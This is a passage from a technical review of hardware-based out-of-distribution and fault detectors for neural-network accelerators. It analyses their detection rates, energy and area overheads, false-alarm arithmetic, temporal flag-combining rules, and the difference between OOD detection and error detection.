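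Borras and colleagues measure how far the AUROC falls from its best value as the hardware gets worse. This helps find acceptable limits, but it doesn't measure how well a device would detect unfamiliar inputs at a particular threshold. They also use the OOD AUROC when choosing their training settings, which may inflate the results.

The evidence for the two measured 65-nanometre chips is weaker. Enciso and colleagues used the 2025 chip to run a classifier that detects people in photographs. Bayesian layers raised the average entropy of its wrong answers from 0.350 to 0.513 and reduced its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, by 32%. The team says entropy also rises for OOD inputs but gives no detection rate. Davis and colleagues altered skin images with blur, poor framing and dim light. Their network kept more of its accuracy than a simpler Bayesian one, but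 they did not test whether it could flag the altered images.

The same gap affects the 2026 ferroelectric design. Enciso and colleagues tested it with a network that finds missing people in aerial photographs, using 20 runs of the last layer. In artificial fog, its average precision was 0.753, compared with 0.697 for the ordinary network, and its calibration was also better. They conclude that the hardware preserves the ability to flag OOD data, but the results support better performance in fog, not the ability to flag foggy images as unfamiliar. If a network handled fog perfectly, its runs would agree on foggy images, so a detector based on disagreement would accept them.

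The claim for the spintronic SpinDrop design is much stronger, at up to 100% of OOD inputs detected. "Up to" makes this a best case, not an average. Comparing it with other results would require the OOD set, the number of runs and the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything also detects 100%. The later *Spatial-SpinDrop* defines OOD data as having a completely different distribution from the training data. Near-perfect detection of such data would be weak evidence that a chip could detect the effects of a dirty lens. The paper also focuses on uncertainty in the data (the first row of the two-class example), although disagreement between runs is the more natural sign of an unfamiliar input.

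### How much precision does the uncertainty need?

Low precision can remove the disagreement that the detector relies on. With two bits, σ has only four possible values. If these are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a standard deviation of 0.04 rounds to 0 and the weight stops varying, while one of 0.06 rounds to 0.1 and the weight varies too much. These errors may balance out over a large layer, but if most standard deviations are small, the layer becomes nearly deterministic.

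On the 2025 chip's person-detection task, two bits for σ were enough to keep the calibration error low, but Enciso and colleagues used four to leave room for harder tasks. The means need more bits because they largely determine the accuracy. In the ferroelectric design, correcting the generators' offsets uses part of the range available for the means, which reduces the means' effective precision from eight bits to about 6.5.

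Only Borras and colleagues measured how precision affects OOD detection across a range of settings. The AUROC loss stayed below 5% when the inputs to each layer had four bits or more. This result does not show how many bits the weights or their standard deviations need. *Bayes2IMC* provides some evidence on weights, since its simulated devices store each probability with about five bits of precision and its AUROC stayed close to the software's.

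Rounding can also distort the final score. Mutual information is the difference between two entropies, which are often nearly equal for familiar inputs. In the ten-bit format of Meyers and colleagues, rounding each entropy to the nearest 1/256 can change the difference by up to 0.004, so a true value of 0.002 could become 0 or 0.004. Because the threshold is set using familiar inputs, errors of this size could noticeably change the false-alarm rate. A few extra bits for the entropies would solve the problem with little added hardware.

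### Can every run be confidently wrong?

The main objection to these detectors is that networks with different random weights can still agree on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network has a single weight w, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and gives input x a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−wx)) of belonging to class A. Suppose also that the training inputs were around x = 1, where the average probability of class A is 0.93.

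At x = 10, far outside the training data, the average probability rises to 0.998. The random differences between the runs' scores are ten times as large, but so is the average score. A run chooses the other class only if its w is negative, which happens in 0.13% of runs. All 20 runs would therefore choose class A in 97% of cases, and the detector would measure almost no disagreement. If the mean of w were 1 instead of 3, all 20 would agree only 3% of the time. Detection therefore depends on whether training leaves enough uncertainty in the weights that affect the output for the unfamiliar input.

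Restricting the randomness to the last layers can also cause the chip to miss unfamiliar inputs. The earlier layers are the same in every run, and they may turn an unfamiliar image into activations that look familiar. The outputs of the random layers may then vary little between runs, as they would for a familiar image. Katti and colleagues cite similar criticism of dropout sampling, which reportedly represents uncertainty less well, particularly for OOD inputs.

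Recent work makes the random networks more varied. In the skin-lesion chip, Davis and colleagues give each weight several bell curves. They train each set of curves as a complete network and use a shared random number to select one set in each run, so the result resembles a small group of separately trained networks. With three curves per weight, the classifier could handle 1.4 times as many cases by itself at the same risk of missing a cancer. These cases came from a familiar set of diseases, so the gain may not carry over to OOD inputs.

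Klein describes a more efficient way to obtain varied networks. Several versions of the last layer share all the earlier layers, and an extra term in the training objective rewards differences between the functions they compute. This was the fastest uncertainty method Klein compared, and it needs no random numbers during use. However, it still relies on the shared layers to preserve what is unusual about an input.

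The amount of randomness also seems to matter. Borras and colleagues found that random weights consistently gave a higher OOD AUROC than random activations. They attribute this partly to quantity, since their ResNet-18 has 11.7 million random weights in one version but only 0.6 million random activations in the other. This favours spreading randomness through the network, whereas most of the efficient chips confine it to the last layers. Running both arrangements on the same chip, with the softmax score from a single run as a baseline, would show how much worse detection is when only the last layers are random.

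## What does detection cost, and when can it save computation?

A detector uses resources on every input, including the familiar ones that need no alarm. Published overheads are hard to compare because researchers count different things. To put two designs on the same footing, a designer needs five figures for each:

- **Added delay before a usable decision.** The system can act once it has both an answer and a flag. If the network takes time t and a detector running beside it takes time u, the added delay is u − t, or zero if the detector finishes first.
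- **Added hardware.** This is chip area or, on an FPGA, lookup tables, registers, memory blocks and DSP blocks.
- **Added energy per input.** This is the detector's power multiplied by the time it draws that power.
- **Added memory and data transfer.** The detector has to store its thresholds or weights, and its inputs have to reach it.
- **Lost throughput.** This is the drop in the number of inputs the device can process per second. It can be zero even when the delay is long, if the detector works on one frame while the network starts the next.

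### A fast decision can still be expensive

Meyers and colleagues accurately call their power-based detector "zero-latency", since its flag arrives before the network's answer. But the sensors and detector add 31% to the accelerator's power draw. If a battery had been powering only the accelerator, adding them would drain it 24% sooner.

The decision logic often uses the fewest resources of any part of a detector. In the power-based design, the sensors account for nearly all the added hardware and power. Sateesan and Dushku's TERMon makes its decision in two cycles, not counting feature extraction.

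A circuit might do that work with little extra computation. If the first layer of TERMon's network applies 3 × 3 filters to colour images, each activation takes 27 multiplications. The two features from that layer need only an addition and a test for zero per activation. Sateesan and Dushku leave this step to future work, so its actual overhead is unknown.

Energy use also depends on what the circuit does between inputs. TERMon's switching activity draws an estimated 47 milliwatts, or 0.7 nanojoules over the two clock cycles of a decision. If the circuit processed 30 camera frames a second and kept drawing that power between them, it would use 1.6 millijoules per frame, over two million times as much. Stopping the clock between decisions would avoid most of that energy use.

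### The methods side by side

The table gives one design for each family of methods. For random sampling, it uses the ferroelectric design from *A 185 TOPS/W/mm² Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (Enciso, Niu and colleagues, 2026). A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Method and design | Added delay | Added hardware | Added energy | Memory and data transfer | Lost throughput |
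|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output score: softmax circuit by Kouretas and Paliouras | Up to 4 ns after the logits | 25,597 µm² at 90 nm | – | – | – |
| Internal activity: TERMon by Sateesan and Dushku | 15 ns after the features arrive | 3,733 lookup tables, without feature extraction | – | 5,760 bits stored; eight 16-bit values and the predicted class sent | – |
| Power draw: Meyers and colleagues | None | 2.3% more lookup tables | 31% more if the sensors run throughout | One to nine thresholds stored | None, unless the accelerator runs a fixed input between real ones |
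| Separate model: single-image encoder by Feng and colleagues | Up to 20.6 ms | A second accelerator, or time on the main one | – | 3.7 MB stored; the whole image sent | None with its own accelerator |
| Random sampling: Enciso and colleagues | About 2 µs per multiplication in the last layer | About 2% more array area | 11 times as much in the last layer | Four extra bits per last-layer weight | The last layer runs 20 times |

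The power-based design is the only one with published figures for both the detector and its main accelerator in the same units. TERMon has no accelerator figures to compare against because its network runs on an ordinary processor.

The percentages for random sampling can be calculated from the published figures for each component. Each compute-in-memory tile contains one array for the weights' means and another for the random part, which takes up 60.1% of the tile. Only the 24 tiles in the last layer need the random array, and the other 1,659 arrays store only means. A full tile multiplication uses 688 picojoules, of which the random array uses 230, leaving 458 for the means. Twenty random passes add 4,600 picojoules to that 458, so the last layer uses 11 times as much energy as it would without sampling. The increase for the whole network depends on how often each tile runs, but it should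 be far smaller.

The output-score row depends heavily on the score. The maximum logit would cost less than softmax, and ODIN far more.

### Why these figures do not give a ranking

The designs use different technologies, and square micrometres have no fixed conversion to lookup tables. Even areas in the same unit may not be comparable, because newer manufacturing processes make smaller transistors. Enciso and colleagues compare their 22-nanometre design with others made at 65, 22 and 16 nanometres, including an FPGA. Some of the 560-fold energy advantage over the 65-nanometre chip may come from the newer process. Their area figure is an estimate, because they designed the layout at 65 nanometres and scaled its area to 22 nanometres using the ratio between memory-cell sizes.

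Overhead expressed as a percentage depends on the size of the main network. Without its bus interface, TERMon's monitor uses 2,335 lookup tables. That would add 2.4% to the accelerator Meyers and colleagues used, but 23% to one with 10,000 lookup tables.

Some of these figures are also better established than others. Feng and colleagues timed their detector on a real board, whereas TERMon's power figure is an estimate from design software and the ferroelectric design's energy figure comes from simulations. A fair ranking would require building several detectors around the same accelerator and setting them to the same false-alarm rate, which none of these teams did.

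### When does stopping early save energy?

Early rejection can offset some of the computation a detector adds. The detector checks the input after one of the network's first layers, and if it flags the input, the device skips the remaining layers.

Suppose the layers before the check use energy E₁, the check itself uses D, and the remaining layers use E₂. A share p of the inputs is OOD, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is a. The share of inputs flagged is

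r = pd + (1 − p)a

and the average energy per input is

E₁ + D + (1 − r)E₂

Without the check, each input uses E₁ + E₂, so the check reduces the average if rE₂ is greater than D. But false alarms count as savings by this measure, so a device that rejected every input would appear the most efficient.

A better measure is the energy used per valid input answered. The device answers a share (1 − p)(1 − a) of all inputs correctly as valid ones, so the average energy has to be divided by that share. Without the check, the divisor is 1 − p. Comparing the two results gives a simple condition for a real saving:

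p(d − a)E₂ > D + aE₁

The right-hand side is the energy of the check plus the energy wasted on valid inputs that the device starts to process and then rejects. If the detection rate is no higher than the false-alarm rate, the left-hand side cannot be positive, so early rejection never saves energy.

For example, a network might use 10 millijoules per image, 2 before the check and 8 after it. The check uses another 0.2 millijoules, detects 80% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution inputs. The table compares a device that often receives OOD inputs with one that rarely does.

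| | 30% of inputs are OOD | 1% of inputs are OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs flagged | 27.5% | 5.75% |
| Energy per input, without the check | 10.00 mJ | 10.00 mJ |
| Energy per input, with the check | 8.00 mJ | 9.74 mJ |
| Energy per valid input answered, without the check | 14.29 mJ | 10.10 mJ |
| Energy per valid input answered, with the check | 12.03 mJ | 10.36 mJ |

The first device uses 16% less energy per valid answer than before, and the second uses 2.5% more. The second appears to save 2.6% per input, but 86% of the inputs it rejects are valid. With these figures, early rejection breaks even when 5% of inputs are OOD.

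Responding to a flag also uses energy. The device can't tell which flagged inputs are valid, so it has to respond to all of them the same way. If the first device used 10 millijoules to send each flagged image to a base station, its average would rise from 8.00 to 10.75 millijoules per input, more than it used without the check.

This calculation assumes that saving energy is the only reason for the check. If the device needs a detector for safety anyway, the check, the false alarms and the responses are already part of the design. Stopping the network after a flag then saves rE₂ with almost no added overhead.

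### An early layer is not always early enough

In Meyers and colleagues' experiment, the detector for the CIFAR-10 network produces its result about three quarters of the way through the computation. If the published power figures apply to that network and its power draw is steady, the sensors and detector have by then used about 23% as much energy as the accelerator needs for the full computation. Skipping the last quarter saves 25% of the accelerator's energy, but only on flagged inputs, so more than 93% of all inputs would have to be flagged to break even on energy.

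The digit detector needs only the first layer, but that layer performs roughly four fifths of the network's multiplications. It connects 784 pixels to 64 neurons, while each later layer has at most 64 inputs. Stopping after the first layer therefore saves only about a fifth of the multiplications. Convolutional networks usually spread their computation more evenly across layers, so an early check can save more.

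Stopping early may also save energy without increasing throughput. In an accelerator with separate hardware for each layer, a rejected input leaves the later layers idle, but the next input still has to wait for the first layer. A design that reuses the same circuits for every layer can start the next input as soon as it rejects the current one.

According to the survey *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2025), a device that chooses the stopping point before running the network can predict the energy needed and lower its voltage and clock speed to suit. These adjustments are more complicated when the stopping point is chosen during the run, as in early rejection. One system described in the survey, PredictiveExit, addresses this problem with a forecast of where an input will stop that takes little computation.

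### What have tests of early rejection found?

Iqbal's doctoral thesis, *A TinyML-enabled approach to embed Machine Learning in Avionics Control Systems*, tests early rejection for very small devices. The first of its two methods, FTO, puts a detector after each layer of a four-layer network. Each detector measures how well the layer's activations fit a bell curve for each class, and a simple classifier turns the results into a decision.

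On CIFAR-10, FTO needed an average of 79.3 million arithmetic operations per image, 25% fewer than the 105.1 million for the softmax score. On CIFAR-100, the reduction was 34%. FTO also had the highest AUROC of the eight methods compared, at 0.913 on CIFAR-10 and 0.895 on CIFAR-100.

The reduction would probably be much smaller in service. Iqbal tested the detectors on 5,000 familiar and 5,000 OOD images, so if the average weights both groups equally, it reflects a workload that is half OOD. If only 1% of inputs were OOD, skipping the entire network for all of them would save only 1%. Iqbal also trained the detectors on 30,000 images that included examples from the OOD data sets, and a designer would not normally have such examples.

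The operation counts raise further doubts because ODIN is listed at 88.4 million operations on CIFAR-10, fewer than plain softmax, although ODIN runs the network twice. The method uses each image's complexity score to choose where to stop. Iqbal used an Arduino board with 256 kilobytes of working memory, but a laptop calculated the scores in advance and sent them to the board. The results do not include energy or time measurements.

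Memory could also be a problem. For each class, FTO's formula uses a table of how the activations vary together. For a layer summarised by 128 values, each table requires storing 8,256 numbers. At 32 bits per number, 100 classes would need 3.3 megabytes, but the board has 1 megabyte of flash storage.

Iqbal's second method, MELOD, scores an input by comparing the density of training data around it with the density around its neighbours. In the published algorithm, the whole network runs first, and the detectors then check the layers from last to first. Stopping early can therefore skip some of the checks, but it can't reduce the network's own computation.

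Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Halt the Hallucination*, describe a newer method with two checks:

1. After a shallow layer, a fixed filter measures the amount of fine detail in each channel. Too much or too little suggests noise, a damaged sensor or an unusually plain image.
2. At a middle layer, the method compares the pattern of activations with the typical pattern for each class, ignoring their overall size.

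The first check stopped over 60% of images from one set of photographs, and the second stopped nearly all handwritten digits. The filter suits hardware well because a circuit can apply its usual weights, 1 and −4, with shifts and additions.

Peng and colleagues added the checks to six existing detectors on a CIFAR-100 network. The average number of operations, including those for the checks, fell by 18% to 32%. They do not state what share of the test images was OOD, but a 32% saving is possible only if the checks stop at least 32% of inputs. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, at least 28% of the inputs must have been OOD, even if the checks detected every OOD input.

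Peng and colleagues give ODIN the same number of operations as softmax, so the baseline for ODIN looks too low, as in Iqbal's comparison. They ran the experiments on a graphics processor and counted operations instead of measuring energy. Operation counts leave out memory traffic, which can use a large part of an accelerator's energy. A search for more recent work found no energy measurement of early OOD rejection on a chip.

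### How costs grow with the network

Monitoring more layers can improve detection. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that no single layer is best for every kind of OOD input. In *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) found that monitoring early layers revealed more of the errors made by networks that locate objects in 3D, but doing so took more computation. Early layers of image networks usually produce larger feature maps, so a monitor has more values to process.

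Each extra check also adds another chance of a false alarm. If four independent checks each had a false-alarm rate of 5%, together they would reject 18.5% of valid inputs. To keep the total at 5%, each check could flag only about 1.3% of valid inputs, so it would also detect a smaller share of OOD inputs.

The effect of adding classes depends on the method. One comparator can find the maximum logit for any number of classes if the logits arrive one at a time, but Sateesan and Dushku's layout needs 32C² + 256C bits of memory for C classes. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary is effectively a class. With 30,000 tokens, the same layout would need 3.6 gigabytes, so the circuit would have to fetch only the bounds for the predicted class.

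The best evidence on how network size affects detection costs comes from circuits that detect faults or attacks. Their costs indicate what on-chip monitoring requires, but not how well it would detect OOD inputs. *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (2026) describes a circuit that detects hidden malicious behaviour, designed for six networks of different sizes. The circuit's area grew from 19,242 square micrometres for AlexNet, an early image classifier, to 44,784 for ViT-Base, an image transformer, and its power grew from 9.8 to 21.3 milliwatts. The added delay stayed between 19% and 20% of the main network's run time.

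In *BARE-AI*, the added time also varies little between networks. However, the accelerator areas used for comparison come from a formula that scales with the number of multiplications, not from independent measurements of larger chips.

A monitor can add proportionally less power and area to a larger accelerator. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) describes a fault detector that adds about 3% to a neural processor's power and 1% to 2% to its area when the processor has a 128 × 128 array of arithmetic units. In the least favourable configuration, the detector adds 23% to power and 17% to area.

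### Transformers and commercial chips

A search of research preprints found no OOD detector built into an accelerator for transformers or language models. The search did not cover the documentation of commercial AI chips, some of which may include such detectors.

The search did find one hardware-based OOD result for transformers, on a commercial Intel processor. Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026), in *TranScope*, used the processor's performance counters, which record events such as memory delays. Their main aim was to find out what data a model had been trained on. The method relies on how a language model looks up words:

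1. The model splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, which points to a row in a large table.
2. Common tokens tend to have low numbers that are close together, so their rows are near one another in memory. Rare tokens have higher, more scattered numbers.
3. Unfamiliar text therefore makes the processor visit more regions of memory and look up more addresses.

On a 110-million-parameter version of the language model BERT, unfamiliar inputs caused about 14 more of these lookups in a run of about 52 million clock cycles, too few to noticeably change the total run time. A separate classifier that combined many such measurements distinguished familiar from unfamiliar inputs with up to about 98% accuracy.

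Many of the unfamiliar inputs were sequences of random tokens, which are probably as easy to detect as random noise in images. The classifier also did well at telling research summaries from company emails, but in that test the tokeniser, which converts text to numbers, was trained only on the familiar set. A standard tokeniser is trained on much more varied text, so the difference between the summaries and the emails could be smaller with one.

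The size of the test set is another concern. In the main BERT experiment, Kalyanapu and colleagues ran 200 inputs ten times each and used 80% of the resulting 2,000 samples for training. Unless they put all ten runs of each input in either the training set or the test set, most of the test inputs were also in the training data.

The classifier takes little computation, about 0.9 million multiplications per input. Collecting its 1,596 measurements is harder because a processor core can usually count only a few kinds of event at once. A device would have to run each input repeatedly or divide its counting time among the events. A practical detector would therefore need to work with a handful of counters.

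Kalyanapu and colleagues also found that unfamiliar inputs drew 2.6% to 4.5% more power, with the largest difference in the largest model they measured. A power-based detector might therefore work on transformers, although Meyers and colleagues had not tested theirs on one when they published their method. Transformers may also need different circuits for their main computation. Enciso and colleagues' tiles cannot run self-attention, the step in which a transformer weighs the parts of its input against one another, because it would require writing new values to memory during each run.

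*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) adds a fault checker to an attention accelerator, increasing area by 4.55% and power by 1.53% on average. The checker detects only arithmetic errors, so it would not flag unfamiliar text that the accelerator processes without such errors.

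## What should a system conclude and do when the detector raises an alarm?

A single flag is weak evidence that an input is unfamiliar, because most devices process far more familiar inputs than unfamiliar ones. Suppose a camera takes 30 images a second and uses Sateesan and Dushku's TERMon, which flags 1.03% of familiar images and 13.6% of unfamiliar images of house numbers. If all 108,000 images taken in an hour are familiar, the monitor raises about 1,100 false flags, or about one every three seconds.

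Now suppose that one image in 1,000 is OOD, and that the monitor detects these images as well as it detects house numbers. In an hour, it would produce these results:

| | Images | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 107,892 | 1,111 | 106,781 |
| OOD | 108 | 15 | 93 |

Only 15 of the 1,126 flags, or 1.3%, are correct. Even if the monitor flagged all 108 OOD images, only 9% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help more, but at the same detection rate it would have to fall to 0.014% for half the flags to be correct.

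The share of OOD inputs matters just as much. If 30% of the images were OOD, 85% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. Designers rarely know the OOD share in advance, and *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) treats it as an unknown probability.

Even a detector with a good AUROC can raise mostly false flags when OOD inputs are rare, because AUROC measures how often a random OOD input looks more unusual to the detector than a random familiar one, regardless of how common each kind is in service. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95, and its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detects half of the OOD inputs. With one OOD image in 1,000, it would raise 54 correct flags and about 1,080 false ones an hour, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct.

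Some false alarms are still useful. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) tested several detectors on CIFAR-10 networks and found that their false alarms were concentrated on familiar images that the network had misclassified. Although these images were not out-of-distribution, a system would have been right to distrust the network's predictions on them.

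### Combining flags over time

If the cause of a flag persists, as fog or a damaged sensor does, a monitor can wait for more evidence. TERMon's circuit stores the last three flags and raises an alarm if at least two are set. Suppose each input has the same probability p of a flag, independent of the others. Exactly two of the three inputs can be flagged in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three are flagged with probability p³. The probability of an alarm in any window of three inputs is therefore

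3p²(1 − p) + p³

In normal operation, the probability p of a single flag is 1.03%, and the probability of a two-of-three alarm is 0.032%. During a lasting shift to images like the house numbers, these rise to 13.6% and 5.0%. The shift therefore makes a single flag 13 times as likely and a two-of-three alarm 160 times as likely.

Stricter rules reduce false alarms further but take longer to raise an alarm. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four flags in six inputs would cause one false alarm in every 9.2 million inputs. The table compares the rules at 30 images a second, using the same flag rates.

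| Rule | Time between false alarms | Average wait after a lasting shift begins |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Two of three | 2.7 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| Four of six | 85 hours | 16 seconds |

Requiring several flags before raising an alarm can make even a very poor check useful. Meyers gives the example of a hardware-fault detector that flags 95% of inferences on a faulty chip but also 36% on a healthy one. If the alarm requires at least nine flags in a window of 11 inferences, the binomial formula gives a false-alarm probability of 0.26% per window and a detection probability of 98.5%.

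These rules give up almost all ability to detect a single unusual input. When an OOD image appears between familiar ones, a two-of-three rule raises an alarm only if the monitor flags that image and at least one of the two images before it or the two after it. The chance of detecting the image falls from 13.6% with single flags to about 0.55%. Even if the monitor always flagged the unusual image, the rule would raise an alarm only 4% of the time. A system that must react to a child who appears in one frame and is hidden in the next therefore needs a separate response to single flags. TERMon's circuit supports this by keeping the flag for each input as well as the combined alarm.

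### When successive video frames are not independent

The formula assumes that flags are independent, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If a reflection causes a false flag on one familiar frame, it will probably cause one on the next frame too.

Suppose the false-alarm rate is still 1.03%, but a frame that follows a falsely flagged one has a 50% chance of being flagged too. The two-of-three rule then raises an alarm in 0.78% of windows, 25 times as many as the formula predicts. Separate false alarms rise from 22 an hour to about 280.

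Dependence between frames also makes misses last longer. If a monitor accepts one frame of a foggy street, it will probably accept the next few. In the extreme case, it either flags every frame of a scene or accepts them all. A detection rate of 13.6% would then mean that 86% of unfamiliar scenes never triggered an alarm, however long they lasted.

Spacing the compared frames further apart makes them less alike but lengthens the wait. Whatever the spacing, the rule and the detector's threshold both need testing on recordings with the frames in their original order. Sateesan and Dushku add that designers need to specify how long the system will run and when an alarm resets.

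### Why does a flag not identify its cause?

A detector compares a measurement with its normal range, and an unfamiliar image, a hardware fault or an attack can each push the measurement outside that range. To test TERMon on hardware faults, Sateesan and Dushku flipped random bits in the network's 32-bit weights, in three random sequences, and tested the network at six points in each. This gave 18 corrupted versions:

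- Eight versions kept their accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points, and TERMon flagged 1.0% to 1.1% of their inferences, about the same as for the intact network.
- The other ten lost between 49.6 and 73.7 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 66.5% to 100% of their inferences, with an average of 88.1%.

The flag rate followed the damage to the network, not the number of flipped bits. Ten flips lowered accuracy by 72.7 percentage points in one sequence, while 200 flips in another did not lower it at all. This is useful on a satellite, where reloading the network after every harmless flip would waste time. Because each sequence builds on its earlier flips, the 18 versions of the network provide weaker evidence than 18 independent versions would.

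An operator cannot reliably tell from the flag rate alone whether the memory or the camera is at fault. A rate of about 1% is normal, 14% matches the house numbers, and 66% or more matches badly corrupted weights, but TERMon also flagged 76.2% of images with severely altered contrast.

The flag rate is an even weaker indicator of adversarial inputs. TERMon flagged 16.1% of successful attacks by one method but only 1.3% by another, barely above its false-alarm rate. These attacks also weren't designed to evade the monitor, so a normal flag rate is no evidence that the inputs are free of manipulation.

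Voltage sensors have the same ambiguity. Meyers trained a fault detector on voltage readings from intact networks and from networks with flipped weight bits. It also detected neurons whose output was stuck at 0 or 1, although its training data included no such faults. After combining several inferences, it detected over 99% of most faults with no false alarms. At 30 images a second, this took the following times for faults in the weights:

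| Network | 1% of weights flipped | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.43 s | 0.57 s | 0.10 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.00 s | 0.33 s | 0.23 s |
| Traffic signs | Not detected in acceptable time | 0.37 s | 0.17 s |

The undetected faults did little harm, lowering the traffic-sign network's accuracy by less than 0.5%. Detecting a new kind of fault is valuable, but it also suggests that the detector responds to many changes in the chip's activity. Similar sensors respond to unfamiliar images, so this detector might report a hardware fault when the real cause is fog. Testing it on OOD images would show whether it does, but the published fault tests don't include any.

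### Using a known input to find a hardware fault

A device can tell hardware faults from unusual inputs by running an input whose correct result it already knows. If the result has changed, the cause must be in the hardware or the stored network.

Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, developed a version that needs only one stored image. It is meant for compute-in-memory chips that use memristors. Before deployment, they adjust the image's pixels until the healthy network's outputs, taken across all classes, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The device later runs the image again, measures the new mean μ and standard deviation σ, and computes

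D = ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

For a healthy network, D is close to 0. If faults change the mean to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 1.2, D rises to 0.043, far above the thresholds of 0.0000001 to 0.0001 that Ahmed and Tahoori tried.

In simulations with 1,000 faulty chips per setting, the test detected every case of variation in the memory devices for six ImageNet classifiers. It missed a few cases in which very few bits had flipped, and a lower threshold caught more of them. These results don't measure how often the test flags a healthy chip. On a real chip, ordinary noise could exceed such low thresholds.

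The method also needs at least about 20 classes, because a mean and standard deviation calculated from a few outputs are unreliable. It would suit a classifier for 43 traffic signs but not one for ten digits. Ahmed and Tahoori put the storage at 12.3 kilobytes, which matches the size of a 32 × 32 pixel colour image stored as 32-bit numbers. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, would need about 600 kilobytes.

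After an alarm, a device could run the stored image and combine the result with what happens next:

| Stored image | Flags on live inputs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal result | Any | Fault in the chip or the stored network |
| Normal result | Continue | Unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, or a faulty camera |
| Normal result | Stop | A brief disturbance, or chance |

The stored image bypasses the camera, so this test cannot distinguish a dirty lens from fog. It can also miss a fault that disappears before the test runs.

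Once the device has confirmed that its weights are corrupted, it may be able to repair them. *BARE-AI* identifies the layers whose activity has changed most and resets abnormal weights towards the normal statistics for their layer. These repairs restored image classifiers to nearly their original accuracy, but language models recovered only partly. Confirming the fault first matters because a repair triggered by an unfamiliar input could alter healthy weights.

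### Can a detector name the type of attack?

UniGuard is designed to identify the cause of an alarm directly from the chip's voltage. *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2023) trained a neural network to sort each voltage trace into one of four categories: normal operation, an adversarial input, a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted during training) or an attempt to copy the model by sending it many queries. The traces came from 400 randomly designed digit classifiers running on an FPGA.

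UniGuard correctly classified 97.4% of normal traces, 94.1% of backdoor traces and 92.0% of copying attempts, but only 68.6% of adversarial inputs, for an overall accuracy of 87.9%. The headline figure of 94.0% counts adversarial inputs and copying attempts as one category, because some copying methods also use adversarial inputs. Combining them is reasonable for deciding whether something is wrong, but the result no longer shows which of the two occurred.

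The accuracy also depends on how closely conditions match those in training. UniGuard detected 83.1% of backdoors and 62.6% of the merged category when the attack methods were absent from the training data. When Yan and colleagues moved the sensor to other parts of the chip, accuracy fell to between 41% and 48%. Adding traces from the new positions to the training data raised it to between 70% and 91%.

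UniGuard's categories are a problem for OOD detection. Yan and colleagues imitated copying attempts by sending pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs to the digit classifiers. These are ordinary OOD inputs for such a network, so UniGuard would probably report a photograph sent for harmless reasons as a copying attempt. It has no category for unfamiliar inputs, and adding one would not help if harmless inputs and copying attempts produced the same voltage traces. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as who sent the inputs and how many there were.

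At 30 images a second, UniGuard's false-alarm rate of 2.6% would produce about 2,800 false reports of an attack per hour. Its hardware uses only 1,051 lookup tables, but that count excludes the neural network that classifies the traces, which ran on a separate server.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A correct OOD flag doesn't mean that the network's answer is wrong. A network may recognise a dog in fog even if its training images contained no fog, and it can misclassify a clear photograph that closely resembles its training data.

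Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that monitors should therefore aim to detect the network's errors. They call an input that the network gets wrong "out of model scope". Their CIFAR-10 network was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of images brightened by a factor of two. Suppose a perfect OOD detector accepts 1,000 ordinary images and rejects 1,000 brightened ones:

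| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, all accepted | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened images, all rejected | 804 | 196 |

The detector makes no mistakes by its own standard. But it discards 804 correct answers and lets 63 wrong ones through.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 OOD sets, with two networks each. Unfamiliar objects are the most favourable case for the detector, because a network cannot be right about a class it doesn't have. Even then, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and every error it missed was on a familiar image. It missed a larger share when the OOD images were corrupted or adversarial.

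They also compared six real monitors and found that the best ones for OOD detection were not always the best for detecting errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) similarly reports that methods designed for OOD detection generally do worse at detecting failures. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) concludes that anyone who wants to catch a classifier's wrong predictions should test the monitor on exactly those.

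A box monitor can detect more errors, without extra hardware, if it is fitted only to training images that the network classified correctly. When Guérin and colleagues made this change, detection rose from 75% to 77% of errors, with almost no loss of precision. TERMon learns its ranges from every training image that the network assigns to a class, including the misclassified ones, so the same change might help it too.

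### Why error monitoring is not enough either

To measure how well a monitor detects errors, designers need inputs whose correct answers they know. Those inputs may not include the situations that cause problems in service. An error monitor that relies on the network's own signals can also fail on the same inputs as the network.

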